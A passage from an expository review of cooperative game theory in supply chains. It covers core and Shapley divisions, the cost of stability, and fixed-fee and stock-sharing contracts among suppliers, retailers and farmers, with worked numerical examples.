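The result depends on how much profit the firms lose by trading separately. In a third example from the paper, two identical retailers each order 49 units when the best quantity for the chain is 48.2. Cooperation raises the chain's total profit by only 0.64, from 2,322.60 to 2,323.24. The supplier earns 121.60 from separate orders, but at most 22.24 in any core allocation.

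The model also keeps the price list fixed. If one large order replaced two smaller ones, a supplier would have good reason to reduce its discount. Guardiola and colleagues leave that possibility to further research.

Every core division corresponds to a set of individual wholesale prices. In the first example, prices of 2.6 for retailer 1 and 2.5 for retailer 2 produce the division (3, 4.75, 7.5). This calculation holds the orders at 2.5 and 3 units, but retailer 1 would order 2.2 units if it could choose freely at a price of 2.6. The prices therefore describe how much money changes hands, but they would not lead the retailers to order the right quantities.

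### Several suppliers

*Allocating the surplus induced by cooperation in distribution chains* (Guardiola, Meca and Puerto, 2023) extends the model to several suppliers with limited capacity. Suppliers that cooperate share their technology, so a group can produce at the lowest cost that any of its suppliers could achieve for the combined quantity. The group can also buy from outside suppliers at their wholesale prices. The core is again non-empty, and the proof again uses an allocation that gives all the profit to the retailers.

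To compensate the suppliers, Guardiola and colleagues take the same amount from each retailer and divide the total among the suppliers in proportion to their output. In their example, a chain with two retailers and two suppliers earns 113.33. The altruistic allocation gives all of it to the retailers, who get 46.67 and 66.67. The compensating allocation moves 20 from each retailer to the suppliers, which leaves the retailers with 26.67 and 46.67 and gives each supplier 20. Under ordinary trade, both retailers buy only from supplier 2, which earns 20, so the compensating allocation gives supplier 2 the same amount as ordinary trade and supplier 1 20 more.

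If capacity is unlimited, suppliers can do much worse. Suppose that either of two suppliers could generate the whole chain's profit with all the retailers, without the other supplier. The retailers and supplier 1 can then claim the entire profit, which leaves nothing for supplier 2, and the same reasoning with the suppliers swapped leaves nothing for supplier 1. Guardiola and colleagues prove that every core division in this case pays all the suppliers zero.

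Their example has one retailer and two suppliers with identical costs. The chain can earn 600, and the only division in the core gives all of it to the retailer. At the listed prices, the retailer would buy 53⅓ units from supplier 1, who makes 5 on each unit, and each of the two firms would earn 266.67. Cooperation would raise the chain's profit by 66.67, but supplier 1 would lose its entire profit.

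The model uses list prices to calculate what the retailer can earn alone, but leaves out the profit that those prices bring the supplier. Price competition is a weak defense of the zero, because if supplier 2 offered the retailer the same goods at cost, supplier 1 could not charge 5 above cost under ordinary trade.

When only one supplier can generate the whole profit, the formula from Guardiola and colleagues can pay that supplier a share and keep the division in the core. In their example with two retailers, the supplier receives about 1,005 of the 2,904.5 available, less than the 1,200 it would earn from separate orders at list prices. Some divisions in the core pay it more than 1,200, up to about 1,562, but the formula does not select one of them.

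### A farmer who loses by cooperating

*Profit allocation in agricultural supply chains* (Bekolli, Guardiola and Meca, 2023) applies the model to a farmer who sells a harvest to several distributors through an agricultural cooperative. The distributors can place a joint order to get a lower price. If they cooperate with the farmer, they sign an exclusivity contract. They then buy at cost, pay a set amount for every kilogram they leave unsold with the farmer, and share the profit from their sales.

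The values in this game include the distributors' profits but not what the farmer receives for the crop. The core is non-empty, by the same proof as before. Bekolli and colleagues propose a core division in which each distributor compensates the farmer, but find that the farmer may still lose.

The paper's example has three distributors and a harvest of 8,000 kilograms. If the distributors order jointly without the farmer's cooperation, they pay the farmer 8,558. If everyone cooperates, the farmer receives 3,104 for the crop and 3,518 in compensation, a total of 6,621. Cooperation leaves the farmer 1,937 worse off, even though the division is in the core. The paper reports the two outcomes as a profit of 558 and a loss of 1,379. Both figures deduct 8,000 for growing the crop instead of the 4,000 given in the example, but the difference between them is correct.

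Cooperation here raises the distributors' joint profit by 5,619 but lowers the farmer's receipts by 5,455, so the distributors and the farmer together gain only about 165.

Bekolli and colleagues attribute this problem to the farmer's role as a "passive agent" in the game. They propose paying the farmer enough to match the highest revenue available with any group of distributors, and charging the distributors in proportion to their orders. In the example with three distributors, the farmer's compensation rises to 5,455 and the division stays in the core. In another example, the division falls outside the core because charging by order size leaves a small distributor with 43.58, when it could earn 48.36 by ordering alone. The larger distributor could easily have paid more, since it receives 4,863 and could earn only 3,288 alone.

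### Sharing sales data among three firms

Leng and Parlar's *Allocation of Cost Savings in a Three-Level Supply Chain* (2009) studies a manufacturer, a distributor and a retailer that can save money by sharing information about demand. Each firm decides how much to stock and pays for leftover goods and shortages. Without shared data, the manufacturer sees only the distributor's orders, and the distributor sees only the retailer's. Orders tend to fluctuate more at each step away from the customer, known as the bullwhip effect, so firms further up the chain find it hard to choose the right stock.

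Leng and Parlar calculated the manufacturer's costs with a formula and estimated the other two firms' costs by simulation, with 30 runs of 5,000 periods. In their main example, each firm's demand information is moderately useful for predicting the next period, and the average savings per period are:

- manufacturer and distributor: $12.31
- manufacturer and retailer: $19.67
- distributor and retailer: $21.62
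- all three: $42.68

A firm on its own saves nothing. The three pairs' savings add up to $53.60, which is less than twice the $42.68 that all three firms save together, so the game passes the test for three firms and has a non-empty core. The Shapley value gives the manufacturer $12.35, the distributor $13.32 and the retailer $17.01. Each pair gets more than it could save by leaving, so this division is in the core.

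Yet the manufacturer would do better to leave if the distributor and the retailer went on sharing data without it. The distributor's orders would become steadier, and the manufacturer would save $17.71 without taking part. Its value on its own in the game is zero because Leng and Parlar define a group's value as what it can save under the worst conditions, which here means that the other two firms stop sharing as well.

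Leng and Parlar restrict the core by also requiring that each firm get at least what it would save if it left and the other two firms still found it worthwhile to cooperate. The ordinary core allows the manufacturer anything from zero to $21.06, but the extra requirement raises the minimum to $17.71. They choose the nucleolus subject to the same requirement, which gives the manufacturer that minimum, the distributor about $11.51 and the retailer about $13.47.

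When today's demand barely helps predict tomorrow's, the manufacturer may not join the coalition. In a second example, all three firms together save only $0.60. The distributor and the retailer can save $0.16 as a pair, and their cooperation saves the manufacturer $0.44 even if it stays out. These savings already add up to $0.60, so the manufacturer's joining would create no extra savings that could be used to attract it.

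Leng and Parlar assume that the firms trust one another, and acknowledge that a lack of trust could keep firms from joining a coalition. This assumption is demanding because the savings from sharing information depend on the retailer reporting its sales accurately.

### Tracing food, and negative payments

In *System-Wide Incentives to Trace Food Processing*, published in the May 2026 issue of *IISE Transactions*, Zhong, Leng and colleagues (2025) study a chain of several farmers, one manufacturer and one retailer. Each firm can adopt a system that traces products through the chain. Adopters may form one or more coalitions, while the other firms decide independently. Zhong and colleagues find that the whole system is more efficient when the manufacturer and retailer cooperate, and that the total benefit is larger when there are fewer coalitions. They prove that the core is always non-empty.

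They examine a standard division called the *CIS-value*, short for the centre of gravity of the imputation set. Imputations are divisions of v(N) that give every firm at least its stand-alone value. The CIS-value pays each firm its stand-alone value and an equal share of whatever remains:

v(i) + [v(N) − Σ v(j)] / n,

where the sum runs over all n firms. In the tracing game, this division is in the core, and it is also the nucleolus if there are at least three farmers. But it can pay a member a negative amount.

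In a game with a non-empty core, the equal share of the surplus is never negative, so a firm's payment can be negative only if its stand-alone value is negative. Suppose that three firms have stand-alone values of −6, 0 and 0 and can earn 9 together. The surplus is 15, so each firm gets 5 on top of its stand-alone value, and the payments are −1, 5 and 5. The first firm pays 1 to take part, but it would lose 6 alone.

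Paying 1 is worthwhile for the firm if it would really lose 6 when left out. But if it could decline to take part and lose nothing, its stand-alone value should be zero rather than −6, and a division that gives it −1 would lie outside the core. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different division, the evenly-split value, which is also in the core and gives every member of the tracing coalition a positive amount.

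### When nothing can be earned without one firm

Some cores are easy to prove non-empty because one firm is indispensable. Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, study a telecommunications network operator and several service providers that could jointly pay for computers at the edge of the operator's network. The service providers would run applications on the computers and collect all the revenue from customers. Only the operator can install the equipment, so any group without the operator earns nothing. Game theorists call an indispensable firm like this a veto player.

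Sakr and colleagues prove that the core is non-empty for expected profits by giving the operator the entire profit and everyone else zero. A group without the operator would earn nothing on its own, so it cannot gain by leaving. A group with the operator receives the whole profit, and it could not earn more by itself because a group can never earn more than a larger one that contains it. The same argument works for any game with these two features, whatever the technology or the pattern of demand.

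Sakr and colleagues say they use this division only for the proof, not as a proposal for sharing the profit. The service providers learn very little from it, because they already knew they could earn nothing without the operator, and the proof does not establish whether any core division would pay them more than zero. A firm with an expected payoff of zero has no reason to join or to leave, and any cost missing from the model would be enough to make it refuse to join.

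In a core division, a service provider never receives more than its marginal contribution to the whole group. In a game with an indispensable firm, some core division gives the provider exactly that amount, the indispensable firm the rest, and the other firms nothing. So a provider that adds 6.25 to the total can receive any amount up to 6.25. A firm that others could replace without reducing the total gets zero in every core division, like the two retailers who competed for a single unit.

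For the actual division, Sakr and colleagues use the nucleolus, which still protects the operator best. In simulations with two service providers and the highest level of uncertainty, the operator made a profit every time. One service provider made a profit in 79 per cent of cases and the other in 69 per cent.

A similar proof works for the one-supplier model of Guardiola, Meca and Timmer, but it gives all the profit to the retailers instead. In both models, the firms that get nothing cannot object because they would also earn nothing outside the coalition. For the service providers, this follows from the technology, since they cannot run applications on equipment that nobody has installed. For the supplier, it is an assumption, and it conflicts with the model's price list.

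## When is the core empty, and how much outside money would close the gap?

The proofs that the core is non-empty rely on simplifying assumptions about costs. In Owen's production games, half the inputs make half the output, and in the pooling games, retailers can run a pool at no cost. The core can be empty if firms have to buy something that can't be divided, share one vehicle's route or pay to run the coalition. It can be empty even when no group's profit depends on what firms outside the group do.

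### Costs that come in whole units

Suppose three firms each have half a truckload to send to the same city, and a truck costs 100 to hire. A firm that ships alone pays 100. Two firms can share one truck and pay 100 between them, but three firms need two trucks and pay 200. No pair will pay more than 100, and each firm belongs to two of the three pairs, so the three firms will pay at most 150 in total. That is 50 less than the trucks cost, so the core is empty.

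If the firms could hire half a truck for 50, the bill for all three would be 150. Each firm would pay 50, and no group could do better by leaving. The gap of 50 is the price of the empty half of the second truck. Any larger odd number of firms has the same gap, but it is a smaller share of the bill. For example, 21 firms would pay 1,050 of a bill of 1,100. With an even number of firms, every truck is full and an equal split is in the core.

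*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) studies players who pool their budgets for projects that they must fund in full or not at all, such as municipalities building infrastructure. Owen's dual prices no longer guarantee a core division in these games. In one example, three players earn nothing alone, any two earn 10, and all three earn 12. The three would need 15 to satisfy every pair. The best stable arrangement is a pair and one player alone, which earns 10, nearly 17 per cent less than 12. Stability here is a weaker condition than the core because it rules out only departures from within a coalition that has formed, so the player left out could still tempt one of the pair away.

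The loss is often much smaller. Among the randomly generated games with up to 16 players that Lee and colleagues solved completely, requiring stability reduced the total value in only one, from 5,609 to 5,606. They warn that this result reflects the games they generated and that other games can lose more.

### Shared vehicle routes

A shared delivery round can have an empty core even if the vehicle has unlimited room. Suppose a client is at the junction of three roads. Each road passes one farm after 1 km and reaches a second after 2 km. A ring road connects the three outer farms, which are 1 km apart. One vehicle collects from all six farms and costs 1 per km.

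A vehicle can collect from the four farms on any two roads in a 5 km loop, going out along one road, across, and back along the other. Collecting from all six farms takes 8 km, because after a 6 km loop through five of them the vehicle has to drive out and back to the remaining inner farm. Each farm belongs to two of the three four-farm groups, so if no group pays for more than 5 km, the six farms together pay for at most 7.5 km, which is 0.5 km short of the full tour.

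This is a *travelling-salesman game*, in which the cost of a group is the length of the shortest round trip to all its members. According to *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025), if every journey is equally long in both directions, the core is never empty with five or fewer players but can be empty with six or more. If the distance can depend on the direction, as with one-way streets, the core can be empty with only four players.

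### The cost of running the coalition

Retailers who share stock also have to negotiate, exchange data and check on each other. Hezarkhani and Kubiak (2013), in *Transshipment games with identical newsvendors and cooperation costs*, asked whether the gains from sharing would cover these costs. In their model, n identical retailers have independent, normally distributed demands, and every link between two retailers costs K. The retailers can organise themselves in two ways:

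- In a *clique*, every retailer has a link to every other, which makes n(n − 1)/2 links.
- In a *hub*, one retailer coordinates the rest, which makes n − 1 links.

The doctoral thesis *Transshipment in Decentralized Supply Chains* derives the conditions for a non-empty core. Let s(n) be each retailer's equal share of the profit before these costs. In a clique, adding one more retailer raises everyone's share of the costs by K/2. The core is non-empty if the last retailer to join raises everyone's profit share by at least that much:

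K ≤ 2[s(n) − s(n − 1)].

Each new member adds less than the one before, so this limit falls towards zero as the group grows.

In a hub, a retailer's share of the costs is (n − 1)K/n, which never exceeds K. If moving stock between retailers is free, the condition is that sharing must beat trading alone:

K ≤ [n/(n − 1)] × [s(n) − s(1)].

With free movement, s(n) equals a constant minus A/√n, where A is the expected profit that a lone retailer loses because it doesn't know demand in advance. If A is 100, the highest affordable cost per link is as follows:

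| Retailers | Clique | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 69.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 81.7 |

When each link costs 10, a clique of five has a non-empty core but a clique of six does not. When each link costs 70, a hub needs at least six members to have a non-empty core. If moving stock is costly, the highest link cost at which a hub's core is non-empty may rise at first and then fall as the hub grows, so a hub can also be too large.

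### A subsidy for staying or a penalty for leaving

When the core is empty, two measures show how far the firms are from a stable division. Both are zero when the core is non-empty.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) considers an outsider who pays the firms an extra amount Δ if they all stay together. The *cost of stability* is the smallest Δ for which some division of v(N) + Δ gives every group S at least v(S). The firms need no outside money exactly when this number is zero, which anyone who knows the values v(S) can check.

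In the earlier example, three firms earn 80 in pairs and 100 together but need 120 to satisfy every pair, so the smallest subsidy is 20. With that subsidy, every pair must receive exactly 80, because giving one pair more would leave another with less than 80. Each firm must therefore receive 40.

The other measure is a penalty ε that any group must pay if it leaves, whatever its size. A division of v(N) is then stable if it gives each group S at least v(S) − ε. The *least core* is the set of stable divisions at the smallest ε for which any exist. In the same example, each pair must get at least 80 − ε. Each firm belongs to two of the three pairs, so 2 × 100 ≥ 3(80 − ε), and the smallest penalty is 13.33. The least core contains only the equal split, 33.33 each.

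The same calculations for the other examples give:

| Example | Subsidy needed | Penalty needed per departing group | Gain over the best split into smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs earn 80, all three earn 100 | 20 | 13.33 | 20 |
| Pairs earn 10, all three earn 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three half-loads | 50 | 33.33 | 0 |
| Six farms on three roads | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the last three examples, the subsidy is larger than what the firms gain by all working together, so an outsider would need its own reason to pay it. A penalty costs the outsider nothing, but someone must be able to collect it from firms that have already left the coalition.

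*Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (2018) proposes combining penalties with subsidies. In the 80/100 example, a penalty of z reduces the necessary subsidy to 20 − 1.5z, so a penalty of 10 leaves a subsidy of 5. *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment* instead changes the game's underlying costs until a stable division exists.

The subsidy can be very large in principle. Bachrach and colleagues proved that in a superadditive game with n players it is at most (√n − 1)v(N), where v(N) is what the firms earn together, and that for large n some games come close to this limit. With 100 firms, the limit is nine times their joint earnings. But an empty core doesn't mean that the firms will separate. *The multi-port berth allocation problem with speed optimization* (2020), which applies cooperative games to ports and shipping, notes that in practice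 a grand coalition may stay together under a division outside the core.

### Too many groups to check

Finding the exact subsidy or penalty requires comparing a division of the earnings with what every group of firms could earn on its own. With n firms there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 1,023 for ten firms and about 1.07 billion for 30. Even one group's value may be hard to find, for example when it depends on the shortest route around many farms.

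Linear programming can find the smallest subsidy, but the programme needs one inequality for each group. To avoid listing them all, we can start with a few inequalities and find the best division that satisfies them. A second calculation then finds the group that would gain most by leaving. If that group would gain anything, we add its inequality to the list, and both steps repeat until no group would gain by leaving.

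Lee and colleagues use this approach to search for the most valuable way to split players into stable coalitions. In a game with 30 players, their method calculated the values of only 766 groups. Within an hour, it found a stable arrangement whose total value was within 1 per cent of the best possible. They estimate that an exhaustive search would take more than 25 years. The game suited the method, though, because a limit on pooling kept most coalitions to one or two players, leaving few groups inside them to check.

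Another approach is to replace a difficult game with a linear approximation. Martínez Mori and Toriello mention that researchers have done this for vehicle routing and for deciding where to build facilities.

Sampling methods check only some of the groups. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) describes one that draws groups at random and accepts a division even if a small fraction of all groups could still do better. This is faster than checking every group, but a group it misses might leave.

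Their own method samples the core. It picks a random direction, finds the core division that lies furthest that way, and repeats this many times. Any weighted average of these divisions is also in the core, so the method never accepts an unstable division, although it may reject a stable one. It doesn't help when the core is empty, and each calculation still needs the value of every group.

### A farmers' association with one vehicle

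Besson Niebles and colleagues (December 2025) worked with an association of farmers in a short food supply chain, one with few intermediaries between farm and customer. The farmers share a vehicle and must divide its costs. Some believed they would pay less by making their own deliveries, and some thought certain other members cost the association too much.

These complaints concern only two kinds of group: one farmer alone, and everyone except one farmer. A division that satisfies all such groups is in the *semicore*. This reduces the number of groups to check from 2ⁿ − 1 to about 2n, but the semicore can be empty too. When it is, Besson Niebles and colleagues prove that the smallest subsidy that restores it is

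c(N) − [1/(n − 1)] × Σ c(N without i),

where c is the cost of a group's tour and the sum runs over all the farmers. In the example with three roads, leaving out an inner farm shortens the tour to 6 km, and leaving out an outer farm shortens it to 7 km. The formula gives 8 − 39/5 = 0.2, less than half of the 0.5 needed for the core. With a subsidy of 0.2 the farms still pay 7.8 in total, so the farms on some pair of roads pay at least 5.2 and would save by running their own 5 km loop. A local council that relied on the semicore here would therefore pay too little to keep those farms in.

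Besson Niebles and colleagues also show that if departing groups pay a fixed penalty for each member, the smallest subsidy that makes the full coalition stable is exactly n times the smallest per-member penalty that does so. If the farmers start from a stable division with the smallest subsidy and then replace that money by each paying an equal share of it, a group's bill rises by one share per member. A penalty of one share per member is then just enough to keep the group from leaving.

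They also show how to limit the subsidy without checking every group. They find a simpler game that has a core and in which no group pays more than in the real one, so the subsidy only has to cover the difference in total cost. For delivery rounds, the simpler game can use the cheapest road network that connects all the farms to the client. Removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that connects them all, so the cheapest network never costs more than the tour. Driving every road in the cheapest network twice covers all the farms, so the tour costs at most twice as much as that network. If distances are the same in both directions, the subsidy is therefore never more than half the cost of the tour. Toriello and Uhan had already proved a tighter limit of one third in 2013. In the six-farm example, the network is 6 km long, which limits the subsidy to 2, compared with 2.67 under the one-third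 limit.

The association used the results in discussions with the local government, which could estimate from such limits how much support the farmers might need. Its actual deliveries are more complicated than the model. They go to several clients within time windows, the vehicle has limited space, and all orders first pass through a depot. Some farmers might find it cheaper to skip the depot if they left. Their group's cost would then be lower than the model assumes, and keeping them in could take a larger subsidy.

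## Can an ordinary contract deliver a core division?

A core division shows how firms could share their joint profit, but not that they would arrive at it when each chooses its own prices and orders. Leng and Zhu (2009), in *Side-payment contracts in two-person nonzero-sum supply chain games*, require that a contract transferring money between two firms coordinate their choices and leave each better off. Most of the papers they reviewed dealt with coordination and left the division of the gain open, while others dealt with the division and assumed that the firms would cooperate.

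Leng and Zhu build the payment from two parts. One varies with what the firms do and steers their choices. The other is a constant that moves profit between the firms without changing what either wants to do. In a fixed-fee contract, the fee is this constant. With more than two firms, there may be no obvious way to find constants that satisfy every group.

### Suppliers who quote fixed fees

In one kind of supply chain, competition finds the constants. Ryan, Shao and Sun, in *Contracting Mechanisms for Stable Sourcing Networks*, study a buyer with several suppliers, such as a steel maker that buys iron ore from a few large mining companies. The suppliers sell the same input, but they have different costs and limited capacity, and the buyer does not know in advance how much it will need. The contract has three steps:

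1. Each supplier quotes a fixed fee.
2. The buyer decides which suppliers to sign and pays their fees.
3. The buyer learns its demand and orders from the signed suppliers at cost.

By the third step the fees are spent, so the buyer considers only unit costs. It uses the cheapest supplier first and moves to the next cheapest when that supplier's capacity runs out, as a single owner of the whole network would.

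In one of the paper's examples, the buyer can sell 10 units for 10 each. Each of two suppliers can deliver up to 9 units, at a cost of 9 per unit for supplier 1 and 9.5 for supplier 2. If the buyer signs both, it buys 9 units from supplier 1 and 1 from supplier 2, and earns 9 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 9.5 before fees. With supplier 1 alone it earns 9, and with supplier 2 alone 4.5.

Each supplier can charge as much as the buyer would lose by doing without it. That is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 for supplier 1 and 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 for supplier 2. At these fees the buyer has the following choices:

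| Suppliers signed | Profit before fees | Fees | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Supplier 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Supplier 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

If supplier 1 asked for more than 5, the buyer would sign only supplier 2 and still keep 4. If supplier 1 asked for less, it would earn less and gain nothing in return. The same is true of supplier 2 and its fee of 0.5, so the two fees form a Nash equilibrium. The buyer is indifferent between its three options, and Ryan and colleagues assume that it then signs as many suppliers as possible. A supplier could also ensure that it is signed by charging a penny less.

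The same fees work for any number of suppliers. Write M for the set of all suppliers and Π(M) for the expected profit before fees when the buyer signs them all. Ryan and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which supplier i charges

fᵢ = Π(M) − Π(M without i),

which is its marginal contribution to the network. In their example with three suppliers, demand is 14 with probability 0.6 and 18 with probability 0.4. The fees are 26.2, 14.2 and 3.6, and the buyer keeps 40.8. When demand is 14, the two cheaper suppliers can cover all of it and the third gets no order. It still keeps its 3.6, which pays for having capacity ready.

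### Why the fees give a core division

The buyer is indispensable, so any group that hopes to gain by leaving must include it. When the buyer leaves with some of the suppliers, it saves the fees it would have paid the others but loses what they add to profit. The network is stable if, for every such group, the loss is at least as large as the saving.

It is, because the suppliers are substitutes. A supplier adds less to a network that already has plenty of capacity than to a small one. Profit is then *submodular*, which means that

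Π(A with i) − Π(A) ≥ Π(B with i) − Π(B)

whenever B contains every supplier in A, and possibly others, but not i. If the buyer drops several suppliers at once, it therefore loses at least as much as the sum of what it would lose by dropping each of them alone. That sum is exactly the total of their fees. In the example with two suppliers, dropping both saves 5.5 in fees and loses 9.5 in profit.

Submodularity also makes it easy to recognise a core division. Ryan and colleagues prove that a division of the whole profit is in the core of this game if and only if every firm gets at least zero and at most its marginal contribution, so there is no need to check the larger groups. In the example, supplier 1 can get from 0 to 5, supplier 2 from 0 to 0.5, and the buyer gets the remainder, between 4 and 9.5.

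The fixed fees therefore give each supplier its highest payoff in the core and the buyer its lowest. If the suppliers' combined capacity is too small to meet even the lowest possible demand, they do not compete, and the buyer earns only what it could make by buying everything from a more expensive backup source.

Most core divisions are not equilibria of this contract. For example, the division that gives the buyer all 9.5 is in the core, but it requires each supplier to charge nothing, and either supplier could add a small fee and still be signed.

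The argument fails if the suppliers make different parts of one product. If the product earns 10 with both parts and nothing with only one, each supplier's marginal contribution is 10, and the buyer cannot pay 20 out of 10. If both suppliers ask for 10, the buyer signs neither contract, and neither supplier can profit by lowering its own fee because the other's fee equals everything the product earns. This is an equilibrium with no trade, even though the core is not empty.

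The suppliers also need to know one another's costs and capacities to work out their fees. Ryan and colleagues consider this realistic for a commodity like iron ore, because the figures for the major mining companies are public.

### The Shapley value in the same network

The Shapley value gives a different division of the 9.5:

| Firm | Fixed fees | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 | 5 | 3.17 |
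| Supplier 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Buyer | 4 | 5.42 |

Supplier 2 gets more than the 0.5 it adds to the full network, because the average also counts the 4.5 it would add if it were the buyer's only supplier. The buyer and supplier 1 together receive 8.58 but could earn 9 without supplier 2, so this division is outside the core.

Ryan and colleagues nevertheless prove that the full network is farsightedly stable under the Shapley value, meaning that it is stable when firms consider the further moves their departure would set off. The proof relies on every smaller group also dividing its profit by the Shapley value. If the buyer and supplier 1 left, they would then get 4.5 each. The buyer gets 5.42 in the full network, so it would lose by leaving, and no supplier can earn anything without it. But once they had left, the two firms might divide their profit differently. If the buyer got 5.6 and supplier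 1 got 3.4, both would be better off than in the full network.

The buyer prefers the Shapley value in this example. But in 38,880 numerical cases with four suppliers, Ryan and colleagues found that fixed fees tend to suit the buyer better when the suppliers have plenty of capacity or when demand is likely to be low, because the suppliers then compete harder. The Shapley value is also harder to use. In the version they describe, each payment depends on actual demand through a long formula, and the firms must already have agreed to cooperate.

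### Retailers who share leftover stock

Competing suppliers in that model set only the fee. Retailers who share stock also decide how much to order, and the way they divide the gain affects their orders. In the pooling games, each group placed a single order. In *Study of Decentralized Distribution Systems* (Anupindi, Bassok and Zemel, 1999), every retailer orders for itself. The retailers cooperate only once demand is known, when they ship leftover stock to wherever customers are waiting and divide the extra profit.

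Dual prices, here the value of one more leftover unit or waiting customer, always divide the gain from shipping in a way that is in the core. With only two retailers, every division in which neither loses is in the core, but some of these divisions cause the arrangement to fail.

Take two of the retailers from the pooling example. Each has a demand of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the price is 3, the unit cost is 1, and shipping is free. Their best plan is to hold 10 units between them, which earns 12.5. Consider two rules for a unit that one retailer ships to the other's customer:

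- **The retailer that supplied the unit gets the whole 3.** Each retailer then orders 10 units whatever the other does, because even the tenth unit sells to its own customers half of the time and brings in 1.5 on average. A retailer with customers already has enough stock for them, so the two never ship anything. Each earns 5, as it would alone.
- **The retailer with the customer gets the whole 3.** Each retailer now stops ordering when the two orders add up to 10. Any further unit would often replace one that it could have had from the other retailer for nothing. Together they earn the full 12.5.

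Both rules give core divisions of any gain from the shipping, but under the first rule there is no gain. Anupindi and colleagues also consider a fixed price per shipped unit, which combines the two rules.

Anupindi and colleagues prove that there is always a rule under which the retailers order what a single owner would order and the division of the shipping gain is in the core. They start with a rule that gives the right incentives and add payments that do not depend on how much a retailer actually orders. These payments leave each retailer's best order unchanged, so they can be set to move the division into the core. They serve the same purpose as the constant in Leng and Zhu's contracts.

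### Holding back stock

This model also leaves out each retailer's decision about how much to share. Granot and Sošić (2003), in *A Three-Stage Model for a Decentralized Distribution System of Retailers*, point out that the model implicitly puts all leftover stock and unmet demand into the sharing stage. They let each retailer decide how much to offer, and show that dual prices may lead retailers to hold some back.

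For example, suppose retailer A has 10 leftover units, retailer B has 8 waiting customers, and each unit shipped from A to B adds 3 to their joint profit. A has more units than B has customers, so an extra unit would add nothing and an extra customer would add 3. Under dual prices, B therefore gets the entire gain of 24.

If A hides 3 units and offers only 7, stock becomes scarce, the price of a unit rises to 3, and A gets 21 while B gets nothing. The joint gain falls by only 3, but A takes all of what remains. B can respond by reporting only 6 customers, which makes customers scarce again and gives B 18.

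If the retailers choose their offers at the same time and split the gain equally when the offers match, both offer 2 units or fewer in equilibrium. If both offered 3, for example, each would get 4.5, but either could get 6 by offering 2 while the other stayed at 3. Together, the retailers gain at most 6 of the possible 24 in equilibrium.

The Shapley value removes this temptation. When a retailer offers more, the groups it belongs to can earn at least as much as before, and the other groups earn the same. Its marginal contributions therefore cannot fall, and neither can their average, which is its Shapley value. In the example each retailer would get half of the gain, 12 if they shared everything, and A would lose by hiding 3 units.

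With three or more retailers, though, the Shapley value may lie outside the core. If one retailer has a single leftover unit and two others have one waiting customer each, the game is the same as the one between a supplier with one unit and two competing retailers, in which a pair gained by leaving. Granot and Sošić find a trade-off in reaching the profit of a centrally run system, because the rule for dividing the gain also determines how much stock and demand the retailers share. Dual prices keep groups from breaking away once the retailers have shared all their leftover stock and unmet demand, but they can also discourage retailers from sharing all of it.

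A price per shipped unit, agreed before demand is known, also removes the motive in the example. At a price of 1, A earns 1 and B earns 2 on each unit, so both want to ship as many as possible. *Transshipment of Inventories* compares such prices with dual prices calculated after demand is known and finds that neither method is better in every case. Its analysis suggests dual prices may be more efficient when the retailers differ more.

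### Choosing when to order

Retailers who order regularly from the same warehouse can save money by sharing deliveries. Each delivery has a fixed cost however many retailers share it, and each retailer also has its own costs for ordering and holding stock. In the cooperative version of this *joint replenishment* problem, one plan sets every retailer's orders, and the core is non-empty.

In *Achieving Coordination in Non-Cooperative Joint Replenishment Games*, Luo and Wang (2025) let each retailer choose how often to order, at intervals such as 1, 2, 4 or 8 weeks. The retailers only have to accept a rule, announced beforehand, that divides the fixed cost of each delivery among those who take part. They do not have to commit to a joint plan.

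Luo and Wang study rules under which retailers pay in proportion to preset weights. For every such rule they prove that one equilibrium is at least as good for every retailer as any other. How close it comes to the lowest possible total cost depends on the weights:

| Weights | Information needed | Total cost in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | Can rise slowly, relative to the lowest cost, as retailers join |
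| Demand | Only order sizes and intervals | Can rise slowly with the gap between the highest and lowest holding-cost rates |
| Holding cost | Each retailer's holding cost and demand | At most 1.25 times the lowest cost |
| Specially calculated | All the retailers' costs | Equal to the lowest cost |

With the specially calculated weights, each retailer pays the same as in a known core division of the cooperative game, so a simple rule for splitting delivery bills can lead independent retailers to a core division. But calculating these weights requires everyone's private costs, and some retailers pay nothing towards the shared deliveries they use. Weights based on holding costs require less information and make every retailer contribute. In a simpler model without individual ordering costs, an equivalent rule also gives a core division.

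The retailers may not end up in the best equilibrium. For example, 16 identical retailers might split the cost of each delivery equally, with each delivery costing 16. Holding stock costs each retailer 1 per week for every week between its orders, and its own ordering cost is negligible. If they all order weekly, each pays 1 for delivery and 1 for stock, or 2 per week. If they all order every four weeks, each pays 0.25 for delivery and 4 for stock, or 4.25 per week.

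Both patterns are equilibria. A retailer that switched from four weeks to two would save 2 on stock but would have to pay for every second delivery alone, which costs 4 per week. With n retailers, Luo and Wang prove that the worst equilibrium can cost at least about 0.47√n times the minimum under any rule that treats identical retailers alike. The rule alone does not guarantee the better pattern, but retailers who can talk to one another could agree on it, because it is better for all of them and none would want to depart from it afterwards.

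### Buying through a joint organisation

In *Collaborative Replenishment in the Presence of Intermediaries*, Hezarkhani, Slikker and Van Woensel (2015) found a rule under which a buyer doesn't need to predict what the other buyers will do. In their model, which draws on the trade in car parts, several buyers each need a range of products. They can buy a product from an intermediary, such as a wholesaler, or order it from the manufacturer, which may be worthwhile only if several buyers order together. A joint organisation finds the cheapest mix of these two options for its members. Each buyer first decides which products the organisation will buy for it, and buys the rest from intermediaries on its own.

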